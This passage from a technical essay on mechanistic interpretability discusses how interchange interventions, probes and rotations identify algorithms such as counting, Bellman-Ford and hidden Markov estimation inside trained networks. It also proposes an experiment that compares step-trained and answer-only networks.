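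In recurrent networks, which carry one vector from step to step, swaps with a learned rotation supported this up-down program when demonstrations and responses used different tokens. When both used the same token, the match was much poorer. More general linear maps then scored above 95 per cent, but they scored equally well for a program that keeps separate counts of demonstrations and responses. The up-down program's count is the difference between those two counts, so a linear map can turn one description into the other. The linear maps did not match every program this well, as a third reached only 72 per cent in one kind of network and 89 per cent in the other.

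In one recurrent network, two neurons closely followed the count, but swapping both produced the predicted response only 40 per cent of the time. Someone who relied on the correlation would have chosen the wrong place to intervene.

Two-layer transformers solved the same task without a running count. When the researchers replaced the whole vector at the latest position after the first layer, transformers without position information continued as if nothing had changed. These transformers recompute the count from the earlier tokens at every step, so a search for a stored counter would find none.

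In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied language models already trained on ordinary text. They gave the models sequences from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step. A good predictor has to estimate the hidden state from the symbols so far. No single algorithm matched the models' predictions across all 12 language models and 75 kinds of sequence.

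Researchers replaced parts of the activity in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to make it behave as if it had seen another sequence. When the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state, this worked for every candidate algorithm, so the test could not distinguish them. When the state changed slowly and the symbols were unreliable, the strongest effect came from a method that learns weights for the last few symbols. A simpler method that uses only the latest symbol had almost no effect, although a probe could read its prediction from the model's activity. The best match was therefore an approximation rather than the textbook method, which updates the probabilities of all hidden states.

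| Task | Algorithm found | Main evidence | Was it a textbook algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in directed graphs | Merging sets of reachable nodes | Changes to attention weights and inputs | Not breadth-first or depth-first search |
| Paths in trees | Climbing from the goal, plus two backup mechanisms | Probes and causal scrubbing | Partly |
| Shortest paths | Comparing spectral positions of edges | Attention patterns and correlation | No |
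| Connectivity | Matrix powers or a neighbour-count shortcut | Proof, weights and tests on other graphs | Yes, with suitable training graphs |
| Counting | A counter in some recurrent networks, recounting in transformers | Interchange interventions | For the counter, yes |
| Hidden Markov sequences | Mostly a weighted window of recent symbols | Probes and interventions | No |

None of these networks turned out to run Bellman-Ford or breadth-first search, though most of the tasks don't require either. On the graph tasks, the networks tended to do much of their computation in parallel, as Saldyt and Kambhampati's hypothesis predicts. There is much less evidence about search in large models. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* cites studies suggesting that language models perform shallow searches before producing a token, and speculates that these models may merge sets of provable facts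 the same way as sets of reachable nodes.

### The case for carrying results over

If a method misses Bellman-Ford in a network known to run it, researchers shouldn't rely on that method to rule out Bellman-Ford elsewhere. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that a network trained only on answers runs Bellman-Ford, and the method wrongly reports the algorithm in 5 per cent of networks that don't run it. If the method finds the algorithm in 30 per cent of the networks that do run it, a negative result lowers the chance from 50 to 42 per cent. If it finds the algorithm in 95 per cent of them, a negative result lowers the chance to 5 per cent.

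Cohen and colleagues found no sign of dynamic programming in their networks. The strength of this evidence depends on whether attention maps and correlations would have revealed dynamic programming if the networks had used it. Researchers could test this by applying the same analysis to a transformer compiled to run dynamic programming.

The argument depends on the known network being at least as easy to interpret as the answer-only one, which is likely but not certain. For example, a swap can fail on a step-trained network because the distance is also fed back as a hint, and the same method might do better on a network that carries the distance along only one path. But if a method reports Bellman-Ford in a network known to run Dijkstra's algorithm, there is little reason to trust it more on a network whose algorithm is unknown.

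### The case against

Success on step-trained networks is harder to generalize to networks trained only on answers. The linear hint decoder keeps each distance in a linear form, which most interpretability methods look for. Answer-only training doesn't require this form, so a method's success rate on step-trained networks may overestimate how often it would succeed on answer-only networks.

This concern arose in practice with the counting networks, which were trained without labels for the count. Rotations found the count in recurrent networks trained on one version of the task but matched it poorly in those trained on a nearly identical version. Answer-only training can still produce a simple encoding. The network proven to implement Bellman-Ford learned without hints and stores each distance up to a scale factor, but only because of a strong penalty on its weights.

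Researchers testing step-trained networks also know the right hypothesis in advance. An interchange test can confirm that a network uses Bellman-Ford, but Cohen and colleagues could not have discovered spectral positions with one. Circuit discovery uncovered the unexpected reachability shortcut, but in a circuit small enough to read by hand.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Suppose a method finds Bellman-Ford in networks trained on the algorithm's steps but not in networks trained only on answers. The answer-only networks either run something else or run Bellman-Ford in a form that the method misses. To tell which, an experimenter needs a test that does not depend on finding the right direction in a node's vector.

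The experimenter could train pairs of message-passing networks that differ only in whether the loss includes the hints. The two networks in a pair should have the same starting weights, training graphs and number of steps, and should keep the path that decodes and re-encodes information, as in the design of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova. The graphs should be sparse, so that finding the answer takes several steps. No shortest path in training should have more edges than the network has steps, since the results of Ye and colleagues suggest that examples a network cannot solve encourage shortcuts.

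The main test swaps the entire vector at one node before the network decodes it. Dai and colleagues use a similar full replacement as a baseline for more specific swaps. In the earlier example, the swap raises a's distance from 2 to 6. If the network runs Bellman-Ford, b's predecessor should switch from a to s at the next step, regardless of how the vector encodes the distance. If the experimenter makes the swap one step before the end, they can read the result from the output decoder, so the answer-only network does not need a hint decoder. The experimenter would then repeat the test with a learned rotation that swaps only the part of the vector thought to encode the distance.

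| Full-vector swaps match Bellman-Ford | Rotation swaps match Bellman-Ford | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The rotation also works without hints |
| Yes | No | The network uses distances but stores them in a form that the rotation misses |
| No | No | The network runs another procedure |
| No | Yes | The vector carries other information that disturbs the full swap, or the rotation gives a false match |

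A match on full-vector swaps does not prove that the network runs Bellman-Ford, because the vector might contain a list of routes or edge weights instead of a distance. The experimenter would still need the controls with untrained networks, other algorithms and wrong causal models.

A third group of networks, trained on the same hints but through a fixed nonlinear decoder, would test more directly whether the results depend on distances being easy to read. The loss would no longer favour storing distances along a straight line. If full-vector swaps still worked but rotations failed, the linear hint decoder would be the likely reason rotations succeeded on ordinary step-trained networks. If both still worked, the decoder would be a less likely explanation, and a failure on the answer-only networks would more likely reflect a different algorithm.
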